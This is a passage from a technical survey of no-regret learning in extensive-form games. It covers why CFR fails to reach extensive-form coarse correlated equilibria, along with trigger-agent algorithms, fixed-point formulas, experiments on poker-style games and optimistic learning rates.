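Suppose player 1 chooses between Out, which is worth 1/2, and In, which leads to an information set $J$ with two actions, $x$ and $y$. Player 2 decides which of these pays 1 and which pays 0, and player 1 does not see the decision. Player 2's own payoff is constant. The players repeat the following two rounds:

| | Odd rounds | Even rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's first move | In | Out |
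| Player 1's strategy at $J$ | $x$ or $y$, 1/2 each | $x$ or $y$, 1/2 each |
| Value of $x$ and of $y$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Regret added at $J$ for $x$ and for $y$ | +1/2 and −1/2 | −1/2 and +1/2 |
| Regret added at the root for In and for Out | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Gain from obeying until $J$, then playing $x$ | 1/2 | 0 |

After any even number of rounds, every local regret is zero and so is each player's external regret, so the record is an exact NFCCE. Yet a trigger agent that obeys until $J$ and then plays $x$ gains 1/4 per round, however long play continues. The learner at $J$ weights odd and even rounds equally, which gives $x$ and $y$ the same average value, but $x$ wins in every round in which player 1 actually reaches $J$.

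The preprint's theorem concerns definite plans, which a four-round version of the example covers. Player 1 still alternates between In and Out, but the action drawn at $J$ is $x$ in rounds 1 and 2 and $y$ in rounds 3 and 4. All local regrets again add up to zero over the cycle. The trigger agent changes only round 3, where it earns 1 instead of 0, so it again gains an average of 1/4 per round.

This play is hand-picked. It shows that low local regret does not, in general, imply an EFCCE, but it does not show what CFR does in self-play, where regret matching sets the probabilities and may never produce such a pattern.

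Morrill and colleagues give a similar hand-picked case based on matching pennies. Player 1 first decides privately whether to aim for equal or different coins, and a trigger agent for player 1 gains a full point per round. But player 2 could also gain a point per round by always playing tails, so the play is not even an NFCCE. The constant payoff in the In/Out example rules out any such gain for player 2.

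### CFR in an extended Shapley's game

Morrill and colleagues tested CFR itself on an extension of Shapley's game. Two players choose rock, paper or scissors at the same time. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, but in a tie both get −1. Player 1 then privately predicts whether player 2 chose rock, before learning the choice. A correct prediction of "rock" earns a bonus $b$, a correct "not rock" earns $b/3$, and a wrong prediction leaves the payoff unchanged. Player 2's payoffs do not depend on the prediction.

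Predicting "rock" is better when player 2 plays rock with probability above 1/4. Learning rules typically cycle through the six combinations that aren't ties. If these occur equally often, player 2 plays rock a third of the time overall. But player 2 never plays rock when player 1 does, and plays it half the time when player 1 plays paper or scissors. Player 1 should therefore predict "not rock" after playing rock and "rock" otherwise.

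CFR cannot learn this rule. If player 2 plays rock with probability $r^t$ in round $t$, the counterfactual values of the two predictions are $r^tb$ and $(1-r^t)b/3$, whichever move player 1 made first. The three prediction learners therefore receive identical values in every round, and because they start from the same strategy, they always make the same prediction. In the even cycle, all three come to predict "rock", because its overall frequency of 1/3 exceeds 1/4. After player 1 plays rock, this prediction is always wrong. A trigger agent that predicts "not rock" there would earn $b/3$ in a third of the rounds, an average gain of $b/9$ per round.

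The bonus also adds the same amount to the values of all three first moves, so it does not affect how the players cycle. Its size only scales the gain from better predictions.

Morrill and colleagues ran CFR with $b=0.003$, using both simultaneous and alternating updates, and with $b=0.3$ and $b=30$, using alternating updates. In every case, the gap between the record and an EFCCE stopped shrinking. A finite run cannot prove that the gap never closes, but the identical learners explain why repeating the same cycle does not help. The experiments used CFR without sampled plans, and the claim of convergence to EFCCE in the preprint's abstract also covers this version.

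### What CFR does guarantee

Morrill and colleagues classify deviations by when the player follows the mediator. In every type in the table except the external one, the player picks a fixed action at a chosen information set without seeing the recommendation.

| Deviation | Before the chosen information set | After it | Equilibrium that rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Plays a fixed strategy throughout | Plays a fixed strategy throughout | NFCCE |
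| Blind causal | Follows recommendations | Plays a fixed continuation | EFCCE |
| Blind action | Follows recommendations | Follows recommendations | Agent-form coarse correlated equilibrium |
| Blind counterfactual | Heads for the chosen information set | Follows recommendations | Counterfactual coarse correlated equilibrium |

"Causal deviation" is another name for the trigger agent's deviation. Each of the three blind types also has an informed version, in which the player sees the recommendation at the chosen information set before deciding whether to deviate. The informed causal version corresponds to EFCE.

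CFR keeps regret low for blind counterfactual deviations. Suppose the player's path to the chosen information set $I_n$ passes through $I_0,\dots,I_{n-1}$, and the deviation plays $a_0,\dots,a_n$ along it. Switching to $a_0$ and then continuing as before changes the payoff by the amount that the learner at $I_0$ records as regret. Switching to $a_1$ at $I_1$ as well adds the amount that the learner there records, and so on. Over $T$ rounds, the total gain is exactly

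$$R_{I_0}^T(a_0)+R_{I_1}^T(a_1)+\dots+R_{I_n}^T(a_n).$$

The local regrets need no reach weights because this deviator always plays to reach $I_n$. In the In/Out example, the deviation that plays to reach $J$ and picks $x$ there chooses In every round. It earns 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even ones, for an average of 1/2, the same as obeying.

This guarantee also excludes some play that EFCCE permits, so it is not simply a weaker form of EFCCE. In another game that Morrill and colleagues study, player 1 privately chooses normal or upgraded seats, then both players simultaneously choose event X or event Y. They get nothing if they choose different events. If both choose Y, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, and if both choose X, these payoffs are swapped. In either case, upgraded seats add 1 to each player's payoff. The mediator always recommends normal seats and flips a fair coin to decide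 whether to recommend X to both players or Y to both. Its plan for player 1 specifies the same event whichever seats player 1 chooses.

Player 1 expects 1.5 from obeying. A trigger agent that upgrades must then guess the event, so it expects at most 1.5. The distribution is therefore an EFCCE, and even an EFCE. But upgrading and then going to the recommended event yields 2.5. CFR's learner at the root compares only the values of obeying and of this deviation, so it moves towards upgrading.

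Blind counterfactual deviations alone do not include external ones. In a game found by Revan MacQueen, player 1 can end play immediately for 1 point or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 moves left or right, and player 1 sees the move and then chooses between −2 and 2 points. Suppose player 1 always ends the game but plans to choose −2 after either move, and player 2 alternates between left and right. A blind counterfactual deviation can correct only one of the two later choices, so it averages 0. An external deviation corrects both and earns 2. Morrill and colleagues corrected their earlier statement that counterfactual deviations include external ones because of this example.

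CFR would correct those choices. Player 2 makes each of the two moves half the time, so the learners after left and right each have an average regret of 2 for the better action. More generally, CFR keeps counterfactual regret low from every information set onwards, not just from the start. Morrill and colleagues use the term "observable sequential rationality" for the corresponding condition on a distribution. A distribution that satisfies it and has no profitable blind counterfactual deviations also has no profitable external deviations. In self-play, CFR converges to the distributions that satisfy observable sequential rationality at the same rate as its average external regret vanishes.

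### Changing the weights

One repair is to multiply each round's counterfactual values at $I$ by the player's own probability of reaching $I$. Morrill and colleagues prove that this removes regret for blind action deviations, but it does not suffice for EFCCE. Suppose a player earns 1 by choosing In twice and 0 otherwise. If the player's strategy is Out at both decisions, the player never reaches the second decision, so the learner there has weight zero and never changes. The first learner then gains nothing by switching to In. A trigger agent that starts at the first decision would choose In both times and gain 1.

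A later information set must therefore serve several trigger agents at once, because an agent may have started there or at any earlier information set on the player's path. Extensive-form regret minimisation (EFR) keeps a separate weighted regret for each possibility. It comes from Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*. For blind causal deviations, write $w_{\hat I}^t=q_i^t(\sigma(\hat I))$ for the player's probability of reaching the trigger $\hat I$. The learner at $I$ tracks

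$$R_{I,\hat I}^t(a)=\sum_{s\le t}w_{\hat I}^s\bigl[v^s(I,a)-V^s(I)\bigr]$$

for every trigger $\hat I$ on the path to $I$, including $I$ itself. With regret matching, the next strategy gives each action a probability proportional to

$$\sum_{\hat I}w_{\hat I}^{t+1}\,\bigl[R_{I,\hat I}^t(a)\bigr]^+,$$

and if all these sums are zero the learner may choose in any way. The player sets the strategy from the root downwards, so the new weights are available by the time the calculation reaches $I$.

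For a fixed trigger, each round has the same weight at all later information sets. CFR's regret decomposition therefore still holds with these weights, so low weighted local regrets imply low coarse trigger regret.

Suppose the learner at $J$ applies this rule after the first two rounds of the In/Out example. With the root as trigger, the regrets for $x$ and $y$ are both zero. With $J$ as trigger, the even round has weight zero, so the regrets are 1/2 for $x$ and −1/2 for $y$. The learner therefore plays $x$ with certainty at $J$ and earns 1 if player 1 goes In again in round 3.

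EFR also handles other deviations that change a strategy one information set at a time. At each information set, the deviator may follow or replace the recommendation without seeing it, or look at it before choosing an action. Allowing every combination of these options usually takes too much computation, because the number of possible memories a deviator could have grows exponentially with depth. For blind causal deviations, the learner needs only one set of regrets per possible trigger, so the number of sets grows linearly with depth.

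In general, EFR must find a fixed point of a linear map at each information set in every round. Farina and colleagues conjectured that blind causal deviations allow a closed-form solution. The regret-matching rule above is such a solution, because each deviation replaces the player's action with a fixed action, whatever the player would have done.

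## Learning dynamics built for the extensive-form notion

EFR reaches EFCCE by storing several weighted regrets at each information set. In 2021, Farina and colleagues introduced an algorithm that instead learns which deviations would have increased the player's payoff, combines them into a single transformation of the player's strategy, and plays a strategy that this transformation leaves unchanged. For EFCCE, a short formula gives that strategy.

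### Low coarse trigger regret gives an EFCCE

Coarse trigger regret is the total that a player's best trigger agent would have gained over $T$ rounds:

$$R_i^{\text{CT}}(T)=\max_{\hat I,\ \hat\pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_i(\pi_i^t[\hat I\to\hat\pi],\,\pi_{-i}^t)-u_i(\pi^t)\bigr].$$

When the players of the matching game alternate between matching on A and matching on B, a trigger agent that plays c after the match on A gains 1 point every second round. Player 1's coarse trigger regret is therefore $T/2$, although the external regret is $-T$.

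*Theorem.* If every player's coarse trigger regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\varepsilon T$, the empirical frequency of play $\bar\mu^T$ is an $\varepsilon$-EFCCE.

*Proof.* The argument for NFCCE carries over, with the altered plan $\pi_i[\hat I\to\hat\pi]$ in place of a fixed one. The plan $\pi_i$ alone determines the altered plan, so rounds with the same combination $\pi$ still contribute the same difference. For any trigger agent $(\hat I,\hat\pi)$ of player $i$, grouping the rounds therefore gives

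$$\sum_{\pi}\bar\mu^T(\pi)\bigl[u_i(\pi_i[\hat I\to\hat\pi],\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\bigr]\ \le\ \varepsilon,$$

which is the EFCCE condition for this trigger agent. ∎

An approximate EFCCE can be a worse approximation of an NFCCE, because a player's gain from declining before play is the sum of the trigger gains at all their first information sets. For the player who sees the thirty-sided die, an $\varepsilon$-EFCCE is only guaranteed to be a $30\varepsilon$-NFCCE. Adding an artificial single-action move before all the first information sets removes this loss of accuracy, because declining before play is then a single trigger deviation.

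### Learning a transformation and playing its fixed point

External regret and coarse trigger regret are both cases of a more general measure. Let $\Phi$ be a set of transformations, each of which turns any strategy of the player into another valid strategy. The player's $\Phi$-regret is

$$R_\Phi^T=\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u^t(\phi(x^t))-u^t(x^t)\bigr].$$

If $\Phi$ contains only constant transformations, which replace every strategy with the same fixed one, this is external regret. For coarse trigger regret, $\Phi$ contains one transformation for each trigger agent. In sequence form, the agent with trigger $\hat I$ and continuation $y$ turns the strategy $q$ into

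$$\phi_{\hat I\to y}(q)(\sigma)=\begin{cases}q(\sigma(\hat I))\,y(\sigma)&\text{if }\sigma\text{ ends at or below }\hat I,\\ q(\sigma)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent keeps the original probability of arriving at $\hat I$ and distributes it according to $y$. The map is linear in $q$.

In 2008, Gordon, Greenwald and Marks showed how to build a learner with low $\Phi$-regret out of an ordinary one with low external regret. The ordinary learner chooses among transformations instead of strategies. Each round has three steps:

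1. The learner chooses a transformation $\phi^t$, which may be a weighted average of transformations in $\Phi$.
2. The player finds and plays a fixed point of it, a strategy $x^t$ with $\phi^t(x^t)=x^t$.
3. After seeing the payoffs $u^t$, the player credits each transformation $\phi$ with $u^t(\phi(x^t))$, the payoff it would have produced.

The learner's external regret compares the best single transformation with the ones it chose:

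$$\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\sum_{t}\bigl[u^t(\phi(x^t))-u^t(\phi^t(x^t))\bigr].$$

Since $\phi^t(x^t)=x^t$, this is exactly the player's $\Phi$-regret. If the first quantity grows more slowly than $T$, so does the second.

In step 3 the payoffs depend on $x^t$, which depends on the transformation the learner has just chosen, so the learner needs a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of payoffs. Deterministic rules, such as regret matching that outputs probabilities without sampling from them, have this guarantee.

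### One learner per trigger and one to mix them

The number of trigger agents grows exponentially with the size of the tree, because each trigger has many possible continuations. Farina and colleagues avoid listing them by splitting the choice of a transformation into two parts.

Each information set $I$ of the player has its own trigger learner, which chooses a continuation $y_I$ for the part of the tree from $I$ onwards. This is an ordinary external-regret problem, so CFR can solve it. A mixing learner assigns a weight $\lambda(I)$ to each trigger, with the weights adding up to 1, and can use regret matching. The combined transformation is

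$$\phi=\sum_{I}\lambda(I)\,\phi_{I\to y_I}.$$

After the round, the trigger learner at $I$ receives the payoffs of its continuations multiplied by $q(\sigma(I))$, the player's own probability of reaching $I$. The mixing learner receives the payoff that each trigger agent would have earned with its current continuation.

To bound the regret, take the trigger agent $(\hat I,\hat\pi)$ that does best in hindsight. Its advantage over the combined transformation has two parts. One is the advantage of $\hat\pi$ over the continuations that the trigger learner at $\hat I$ chose, which is at most that learner's regret $R_{\hat I}^T$. The other is the advantage of always using trigger $\hat I$ over the chosen weights, which is at most the mixing learner's regret $R_\lambda^T$. Therefore

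$$R_i^{\text{CT}}(T)\ \le\ R_\lambda^T+\max_{I}R_I^T.$$

The bound contains the largest of the trigger learners' regrets and not their sum, because a trigger agent deviates at only one information set.

### The fixed-point formula

Consider one sequence $(I,a)$, the choice of action $a$ at $I$. A trigger agent changes the player's probability of this sequence only if its trigger is $I$ or an earlier information set on the player's path to $I$. Write $I'\preceq I$ for these triggers and $d_I=\sum_{I'\preceq I}\lambda(I')$ for their total weight. The remaining weight, $1-d_I$, leaves the probability alone, so

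$$\phi(q)(I,a)=(1-d_I)\,q(I,a)+\sum_{I'\preceq I}\lambda(I')\,q(\sigma(I'))\,y_{I'}(I,a).$$

At a fixed point the left-hand side equals $q(I,a)$. Moving the first term on the right across and dividing by $d_I$ gives

$$q(I,a)=\frac{1}{d_I}\sum_{I'\preceq I}\lambda(I')\,q(\sigma(I'))\,y_{I'}(I,a).$$

Every $q(\sigma(I'))$ on the right-hand side belongs to a sequence that ends before $I$. A program that works down from the root has already computed these values, so it can fill in the strategy in one pass. If $d_I=0$, no trigger agent changes the probabilities at $I$, so the program can split $q(\sigma(I))$ among the actions in any way. Farina and colleagues split it evenly.

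The result must also satisfy the sequence-form constraints, so the probabilities at $I$ have to add up to $q(\sigma(I))$. To check this, we sum the formula over $a$. The trigger $I$ contributes $\lambda(I)\,q(\sigma(I))$, because its continuation assigns a total of 1 at $I$. Each earlier trigger $I'$ contributes $\lambda(I')\,q(\sigma(I'))\,y_{I'}(\sigma(I))$, and by the formula applied to the sequence $\sigma(I)$, these contributions add up to $(d_I-\lambda(I))\,q(\sigma(I))$. The total is $d_I\,q(\sigma(I))$, and dividing by $d_I$ gives $q(\sigma(I))$.

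The computation takes time proportional to $|\Sigma_i|D_i$, where $|\Sigma_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s sequences and $D_i$ is the largest number of moves the player makes on any path. Updating the trigger learners takes about as long, since each sequence belongs to the learner of every trigger above it. CFR makes only one pass over the player's sequences per round, so a round of learning the stronger equilibrium takes roughly $D_i$ times as long. This factor is 1 for the player who sees the die and moves once.

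### One round in the In/Out game

In the game from the previous section, player 1 chooses In or Out at the root, and In leads to an information set $J$ with actions $x$ and $y$. Suppose the mixing learner gives weight 0.6 to the root and 0.4 to $J$. The root's trigger learner proposes In and Out with probability 0.5 each, and $x$ with probability 1 after In. The trigger learner at $J$ proposes $y$ with probability 1.

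At the root, only the root's own trigger matters, so $d=0.6$ and

$$q(\text{In})=\frac{0.6\cdot1\cdot0.5}{0.6}=0.5,\qquad q(\text{Out})=0.5.$$

At $J$ both triggers matter, so $d=1$ and

$$q(\text{In–}x)=0.6\cdot1\cdot0.5+0.4\cdot0.5\cdot0=0.3,\qquad q(\text{In–}y)=0.6\cdot1\cdot0+0.4\cdot0.5\cdot1=0.2.$$

Player 1 therefore goes In half the time and then plays $x$ with probability 0.6. Applying the two trigger agents to this strategy and averaging the results gives the same strategy back:

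| | Out | In | In–$x$ | In–$y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the root's agent (weight 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the agent at $J$ (weight 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Suppose in this round Out pays 1/2, $x$ pays 1 and $y$ pays 0. Player 1 earns $0.25+0.3=0.55$ on average. The root's agent would have earned 0.75 and the agent at $J$ would have earned 0.25, and their weighted average is also 0.55. The mixing learner adds 0.20 to its regret for the root and subtracts 0.30 from its regret for $J$. At $J$, the trigger learner records that $x$ would have earned 0.5 and $y$ nothing, so it adds 0.5 to its regret for $x$.

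The figure is 0.5 rather than 1 because player 1 plays In only half the time. In a round when player 1 plays Out for certain, the learner at $J$ records zero for both actions, whereas CFR's learner at $J$ would still give that round full weight.

### Why EFCE needs Markov chains

Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021) use the same construction for EFCE in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*. A trigger in EFCE is an information set together with a particular recommended action, so the transformation of the probabilities at $I$ depends on those same probabilities, and they can no longer be computed one by one by working down from the root.

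Their worked example includes an information set with two actions, 1 and 2. One trigger agent, with weight 1/2, switches to 2 whenever it hears 1. Another, with weight 1/3, switches to 1 whenever it hears 2. The third, with weight 1/6, deviates only further down the tree. A fixed point must satisfy

$$q(1)=\tfrac12\,q(1)+\tfrac13\,q(2),\qquad q(1)+q(2)=1,$$

so $q(1)=2/5$ and $q(2)=3/5$. These equations describe a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the states are the actions, and the chain moves from 1 to 2 with probability 1/2 and from 2 to 1 with probability 1/3. The player needs its stationary distribution, which is the mixture of states that a step of the chain leaves unchanged.

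Every round requires such a calculation at each information set with several actions, and the work per calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of actions.

EFCCE also involves a Markov chain, but a very simple one. A trigger agent that refuses a recommendation before hearing it chooses its replacement action independently of what was recommended. The chain stays in its current state with probability $1-d_I$ and otherwise jumps to an action drawn from a distribution that does not depend on that state. This distribution is therefore the stationary distribution, and the fixed-point formula computes it directly.

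The saving is in the work per round and not in the guaranteed number of rounds. Both papers prove the same bound for their respective regrets,

$$R_i^T\ \le\ 2\Delta\,|\Sigma_i|\,\sqrt T,$$

so in both cases the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. A later paper, *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022), gives another closed form for the EFCCE fixed points and a faster rate for EFCE.

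### From mixed strategies to a record of play

The bound applies to the mixed strategies the algorithm produces. Because trigger transformations are linear, the average of the players' joint strategies over all rounds is an approximate EFCCE without any sampling error. As with NFCCE, a mediator can draw everyone's plans from a random past round, but under EFCCE it must keep the round number secret, because players can still refuse during play and could use the number to decide when refusing would benefit them.

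If the players sample deterministic plans and the record contains those samples, the sampling adds to the error. The EFCE paper uses Azuma's inequality to bound the extra regret by $\Delta\sqrt{8T\ln(1/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof has a gap because it applies the inequality to the most profitable deviation, which depends on the samples, while the inequality only covers a deviation chosen in advance.

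Covering all deviations at once closes the gap at a modest cost. A player has fewer than $2^{|\Sigma_i|}$ coarse trigger deviations, because each picks out a different set of sequences. The extra term is then at most

$$\Delta\sqrt{8T\,\bigl(|\Sigma_i|\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)\bigr)},$$

which still grows only with $\sqrt T$ and depends less steeply on the size of the tree than the main bound does. A similar count works for EFCE, so the convergence rates in both papers survive.

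### Experiments

Farina and colleagues compared the EFCCE algorithm with its EFCE counterpart on four games. The EFCE algorithm found stationary distributions by power iteration, which applies the chain repeatedly until the distribution stops changing. Power iteration usually took fewer than ten repetitions to reach a tolerance of $10^{-6}$.

| Game | Information sets per player | Sequences per player | Rounds | Time per round |
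|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 3 players, 4 ranks | 16 | 33 | 5,000 | Comparable |
| Goofspiel, 3 players, 3 ranks | 837 | 934 | 1,000 | Comparable |
| Leduc poker, 3 players, 3 ranks | 3,294 | 7,687 | 1,000 | Comparable |
| Battleship, 2 players, 3×2 grid | 1,413 and 1,873 | 2,965 and 4,101 | 10,000 | EFCCE about 30% faster |

The gap to EFCCE is the most that any player could gain through a coarse trigger deviation from the record of play. The EFCCE algorithm had the smaller gap in all four games, often by a wide margin. In Goofspiel, its record became an exact EFCCE after about 500 rounds.

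The comparison favours the EFCCE algorithm, since the EFCE algorithm also guards against deviations that this gap does not measure, but it is still the relevant one for someone who needs only an EFCCE. The evidence for faster rounds is weaker, because avoiding Markov chains, the new algorithm's main selling point, saved noticeable time in only one of four games.

The sizes of the games help explain why. Every information set in Kuhn poker has two actions, and a two-state chain is trivial to solve. In this version of Goofspiel, most information sets leave only one card to play because the last bid is forced. Farina and colleagues attribute the difference in Battleship to its larger maximum number of actions at a decision point. The saving should be greater in games where players often choose among dozens of moves, such as no-limit poker with many bet sizes, but the experiments did not test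 such a game.

The theoretical bound is too loose to be of much use for these runs. After 5,000 rounds, it limits the gap to 93% of the payoff range in Kuhn poker and to more than the whole range in the other three games. Both algorithms' actual gaps were far smaller. Farina and colleagues did not test ordinary CFR, so the experiments don't show how much its lack of a guarantee for EFCCE matters in standard test games.

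### Larger sets of deviations

The same construction can protect against more deviations than EFCE does, but the player's next strategy becomes harder to find as $\Phi$ grows.

| Transformations in $\Phi$ | Equilibrium | How the player finds the next strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | NFCCE | Plays the constant itself |
| Coarse trigger | EFCCE | Computes weighted averages from the root down |
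| Trigger | EFCE | Solves a Markov chain at each information set |
| All linear | Linear correlated equilibrium | Finds a fixed point for the whole strategy at once |
| All | NFCE | May need exponentially many rounds for small errors |

Linear transformations can move probability between branches of the tree, which no trigger agent can do. Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, illustrate this with the EFCE of von Stengel and Forges's signalling game, in which the company accepts only the letter assigned to strong applicants. The applicant's strategy specifies what to send when strong, and a linear transformation can make a weak applicant send the same letter:

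$$q'(\text{weak, eager})=q(\text{strong, eager}),\qquad q'(\text{weak, generic})=q(\text{strong, generic}).$$

The weak applicant is now always accepted, and the applicant's average payoff rises from 3.5 to 5. In effect, the weak applicant asks the mediator which letter a strong one would have received. An EFCE mediator would not answer, so the distribution is an EFCE but not a linear correlated equilibrium.

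Players can still efficiently minimize regret against all linear transformations of their strategies on game trees. Methods from 2023 and 2024 keep this regret within a polynomial in the size of the game times $\sqrt T$ against any opponents, and Pollatos and Marchesi prove that it grows only logarithmically in $T$ when all players use their algorithm.

The first step in the construction of Gordon, Greenwald and Marks is to learn with low external regret over a set of transformations. Outside game trees, where a player may choose from any convex set in $d$ dimensions, this step is computationally intractable for the set of all linear maps, even though a fixed point of a linear map is easy to compute. The first efficient method to avoid this problem, published in 2025, needed at least on the order of $d^8/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for an average regret of $\varepsilon$. Anagnostides, Farina and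 colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, reduce this to about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. Their algorithm chooses each round's strategy by solving a small zero-sum game instead of learning a transformation. They also prove that, in general, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor once $T$ is large. However, their algorithm first has to rescale the strategy set, which may itself be slow.

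Nonlinear transformations raise a different difficulty, because their fixed points can be as hard to find as Nash equilibria. The player can avoid computing a fixed point by randomising over several strategies. Starting from any strategy $x$, the player applies $\phi$ repeatedly to get $x,\phi(x),\phi(\phi(x)),\dots$, and draws one of the first $L$ strategies at random. Applying $\phi$ to the draw shifts each entry one place along the list, so the average strategy changes by only $(\phi^L(x)-x)/L$. This change is negligible when $L is large, which is enough for the construction when payoffs are linear.

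This idea makes learning efficient for any $\Phi$ whose transformations are combinations of polynomially many fixed features, such as low-degree polynomials. The exponential lower bound that Anagnostides and colleagues proved for trees applies when $\Phi$ contains every transformation.

Some deviations beyond the constant ones need no fixed-point step. In *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study transformations that move a strategy $x$ to the point $x'$ that minimises $f(x')+\tfrac12\|x'-x\|^2$ for some function $f$. They prove that online gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction of higher payoff after each round, keeps regret against all such transformations at order $\sqrt T$. After a simple reduction, this result covers linear transformations with a symmetric matrix. Coarse trigger transformations are linear but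 usually not symmetric. In the In/Out game, the coarse trigger transformation that always plays action $x$ at $J$ fails this symmetry condition, so the theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches an EFCCE.

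## How many rounds are needed with full feedback

Over $T$ rounds, CFR, EFR and the trigger-agent algorithm of 2021 all keep regret below a multiple of $\sqrt T$. Their error, meaning their distance from an equilibrium, therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, and halving it takes four times as many rounds. No learner can guarantee a better rate against opponents who may do anything. Opponents are more predictable when all players are learning in the same fixed game, and theorists have used this to reduce the guaranteed error to order $1/T$ for NFCCE and $(\log T)/T$ for EFCCE. The number of rounds also depends on the size of the tree, and a hardness result limits how much any efficient learner can reduce this dependence. Throughout, payoffs lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, and feedback is full, which means that after each round players learn what each of their plans would have earned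 on average against the others' strategies.

### Multiplicative weights on a tree

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, chooses each plan $\pi$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta U^t(\pi)}$, where $U^t(\pi)$ is the total payoff the plan would have earned so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate. If a player has $P$ plans and $\eta$ is tuned to the number of rounds $T$, external regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln P}$. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues note in *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023) that this bound has the best possible order against adversarial payoffs.

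The bound is usable on trees because it depends on $P$ only through $\ln P$, which is at most $X_i\ln A_i$. For the player who sees the thirty-sided die, $\ln P$ is 20.8, and the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after about 8,300 rounds. The difficulty was having to update a billion weights in each round.

*Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (2022) removes that obstacle. A plan's total payoff is a sum of contributions from the moves it contains, so its weight is a product, and the sum of all the weights factorises along the tree. Let $L(I,a)$ be the total, over past rounds, of the contribution from leaves that follow action $a$ at $I$ without another move by the player. Working up from the last information sets, a program computes

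$$W(I)=\sum_{a\in A(I)}e^{\eta L(I,a)}\prod_{I'\in C(I,a)}W(I'),$$

where $C(I,a)$ again contains the information sets where the player may move next. The player then chooses $a$ at $I$ with probability equal to its term in this sum divided by $W(I)$. The resulting play is exactly that of multiplicative weights over whole plans. For the die, the sum of $2^{30}$ weights becomes a product of thirty brackets with two terms each, so sixty exponentials replace a billion.

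### Predicting the next payoff

A plan's expected payoff in a fixed game changes only when the other players change their strategies. If they learn slowly, the last round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's. Optimistic learning rules use that forecast. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games*, write out the optimistic form of multiplicative weights, which amounts to counting the latest round twice:

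$$x^{t+1}(\pi)\ \propto\ \exp\bigl(\eta\,[\,U^t(\pi)+u^t(\pi)\,]\bigr).$$

In the four-round coin game of the first section, always showing heads would have earned 3 and always showing tails 1, and the opponent showed heads in round 4. With $\eta=1/2$, ordinary multiplicative weights shows heads in round 5 with probability 0.73. The optimistic rule counts round 4 twice, so the totals become 4 and 1 and the probability rises to 0.82. On a tree, the recursion above still works, with the latest contribution to each $L(I,a)$ added a second time.

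Some change of this kind is necessary because, as Chen and Peng proved in 2020, when two players both use ordinary multiplicative weights, in some games regret grows like $\sqrt T$ whatever the learning rate.

The analysis of optimism rests on an inequality that Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire introduced in 2015 under the name RVU, for "regret bounded by variation in utilities". Let $\delta_i^t$ be the largest change in the payoff of any of player $i$'s plans between rounds $t-1$ and $t$, and let $m_i^t$ be how far player $i$'s own strategy moved, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities. For optimistic multiplicative weights,

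$$R_i^T\ \le\ \frac{\ln P}{\eta}+\eta\sum_{t}(\delta_i^t)^2-\frac{1}{4\eta}\sum_{t}(m_i^t)^2.$$

Surprises raise the bound, and the player's own movement lowers it. In self-play these quantities are linked, because one player's surprises come from the others' movement: $\delta_i^t\le\sum_{j\ne i}m_j^t$. Squaring this and adding up over all $n$ players gives

$$\sum_i(\delta_i^t)^2\ \le\ (n-1)^2\sum_j(m_j^t)^2.$$

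With $\eta=1/(2(n-1))$, the negative terms therefore cancel the positive ones completely. The players' regrets add up to at most $2n(n-1)\ln P$, plus a small constant from the first round, for any number of rounds.

An equilibrium needs every player's regret to be low, and a low sum does not ensure that. In the matching game, player 1's external regret was $-T$, which could offset a regret of $T$ for another player. Syrgkanis and co-authors dealt with this by making every player's strategy change slowly. Strategies move by at most a constant multiple of $\eta$ per round, so each player's surprises add at most order $\eta\cdot T\cdot(n\eta)^2$ to their regret. Choosing $\eta$ of order $n^{-1/2}T^{-1/4}$ balances this against $(\ln P)/\eta$, which makes each player's regret of order $\sqrt n\,\ln P\;T^{1/4}$. The average error therefore falls like $T^{-3/4}$.

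### From $T^{1/4}$ to constant regret

In 2021, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich proved that the same optimistic rule keeps each player's regret within order $n\ln P\,\log^4T$. They showed that under self-play, the payoffs change little from round to round, and their higher-order differences (the changes in those changes, and so on) are also small. The kernelised algorithm achieves this rate on trees.

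Later methods dealt with negative regret directly. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) explains one from 2022, called lifting. The learner chooses an extra number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 along with its strategy, and measures every payoff relative to what the player actually earned. The strategy played then always scores zero, and a fixed alternative $\hat x$ with number $\hat\lambda$ scores $\hat\lambda$ times the player's regret for not having used $\hat x$. If the regret is negative, the best choice in hindsight is $\hat\lambda=0$, so regret in the lifted problem equals $\max(R_i^T,0)$. Because this is never negative, one player's regret cannot offset another's in the sum, and a bound on the sum is also a bound for each player.

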